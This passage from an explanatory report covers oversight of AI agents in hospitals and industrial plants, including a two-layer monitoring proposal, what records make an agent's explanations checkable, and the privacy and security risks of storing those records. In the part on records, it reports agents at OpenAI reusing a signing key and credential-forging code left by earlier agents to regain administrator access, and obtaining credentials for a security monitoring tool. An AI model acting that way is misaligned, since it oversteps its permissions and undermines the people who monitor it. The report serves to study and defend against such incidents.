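Collaco and colleagues found that the studies rarely described human oversight, and that none clearly set out how clinicians would supervise the agent or step in. One of the systems, DSM5AgentFlow, simulates an interview between a therapist and a client, then links the answers to psychiatric diagnostic criteria. Its developers present the assessments as transparent and auditable, but did not formally test this with users or check that the written rationale matches how the system reached its diagnosis.

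Vendors already sell agents to hospitals, and the interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that people supervise nearly everything these agents do. The review points to a lack of published tests of whether explanations improve that supervision, not to a lack of agents in hospitals. Individual specialties look similar. Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho (2025), in *From chat to act*, knew of no published real-world use of fully autonomous agents in rheumatology.

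In industrial safety, the emphasis is on speed. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that uses sensors to watch for leaks while liquid hydrogen fuel is being transferred, warns an operator and starts the ventilation. The paper proposes monitoring this agent with two layers. The first detects inputs unlike those the agent learned from. The second shows the agent's internal workings, so that the operator can tell a failure from a sensible response to something new and switch to a fallback if necessary.

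The order makes sense, since an unfamiliar input may be harmless and an operator can't tell from the alert alone whether it is. But a suspected hydrogen leak leaves less time for reading than a referral does, so the plant should probably start the ventilation before the operator studies the explanation.

The proposal is conceptual and does not include a system tested in real use. Flehmig and colleagues also assume that the surrounding software works reliably and exclude failed connections between programs. This simplifies the analysis but leaves out faults like the timeout in the invented referral run. Most published evidence on monitors in daily use concerns coding agents, and the results are reported by the companies that built the monitors.

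### Records and their risks

An explanation that somebody can check requires more than a log of actions. Collaco and colleagues recommend that a healthcare agent keep:

- a link from each citation to the exact passage it relies on
- the original output of each tool
- the agent's intermediate states, and which earlier states each one depended on
- any uncertainty, disagreement or conflicting evidence

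In the invented run, the second item would preserve the timeout, and the third would show that "approved" came from the timeout. Replay also requires the versions and settings that Ezell and colleagues list. A probe requires the model's internal activity or a way to recreate it.

Keeping reasoning traces adds to the privacy risk of storing patients' records, because a trace can contain guesses that no doctor made, such as a suspected anxiety disorder. If hospital staff can search the traces, they may treat such a guess as part of the patient's history.

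Privacy rules can also limit what monitoring studies find. Anthropic compared automatic and manual approval using only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. This protects the other users, but people who opt in may work on less sensitive projects, where a mistake does less damage.

Stored records are also a security risk. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model at OpenAI found material that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the company's package service, including a signing key and code for forging credentials. The later agents used it to regain administrator access. Agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool that day. Agents can therefore use evidence from one incident in the next, unless investigators move it somewhere agents cannot reach.

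A hospital could reduce these risks by keeping full records only for flagged runs, but it would then delete the evidence of every unsafe run the monitor missed. In the earlier example with two checks, the monitor would miss about two unsafe runs a day, and the hospital would learn of some only when a patient complained. It would be safer to encrypt the full record of every run, store it where the agent has no access, and delete it once the patient has been seen and the time for a complaint has passed. Staff could work from a short summary without names and open the full record only to investigate an alert or a complaint.
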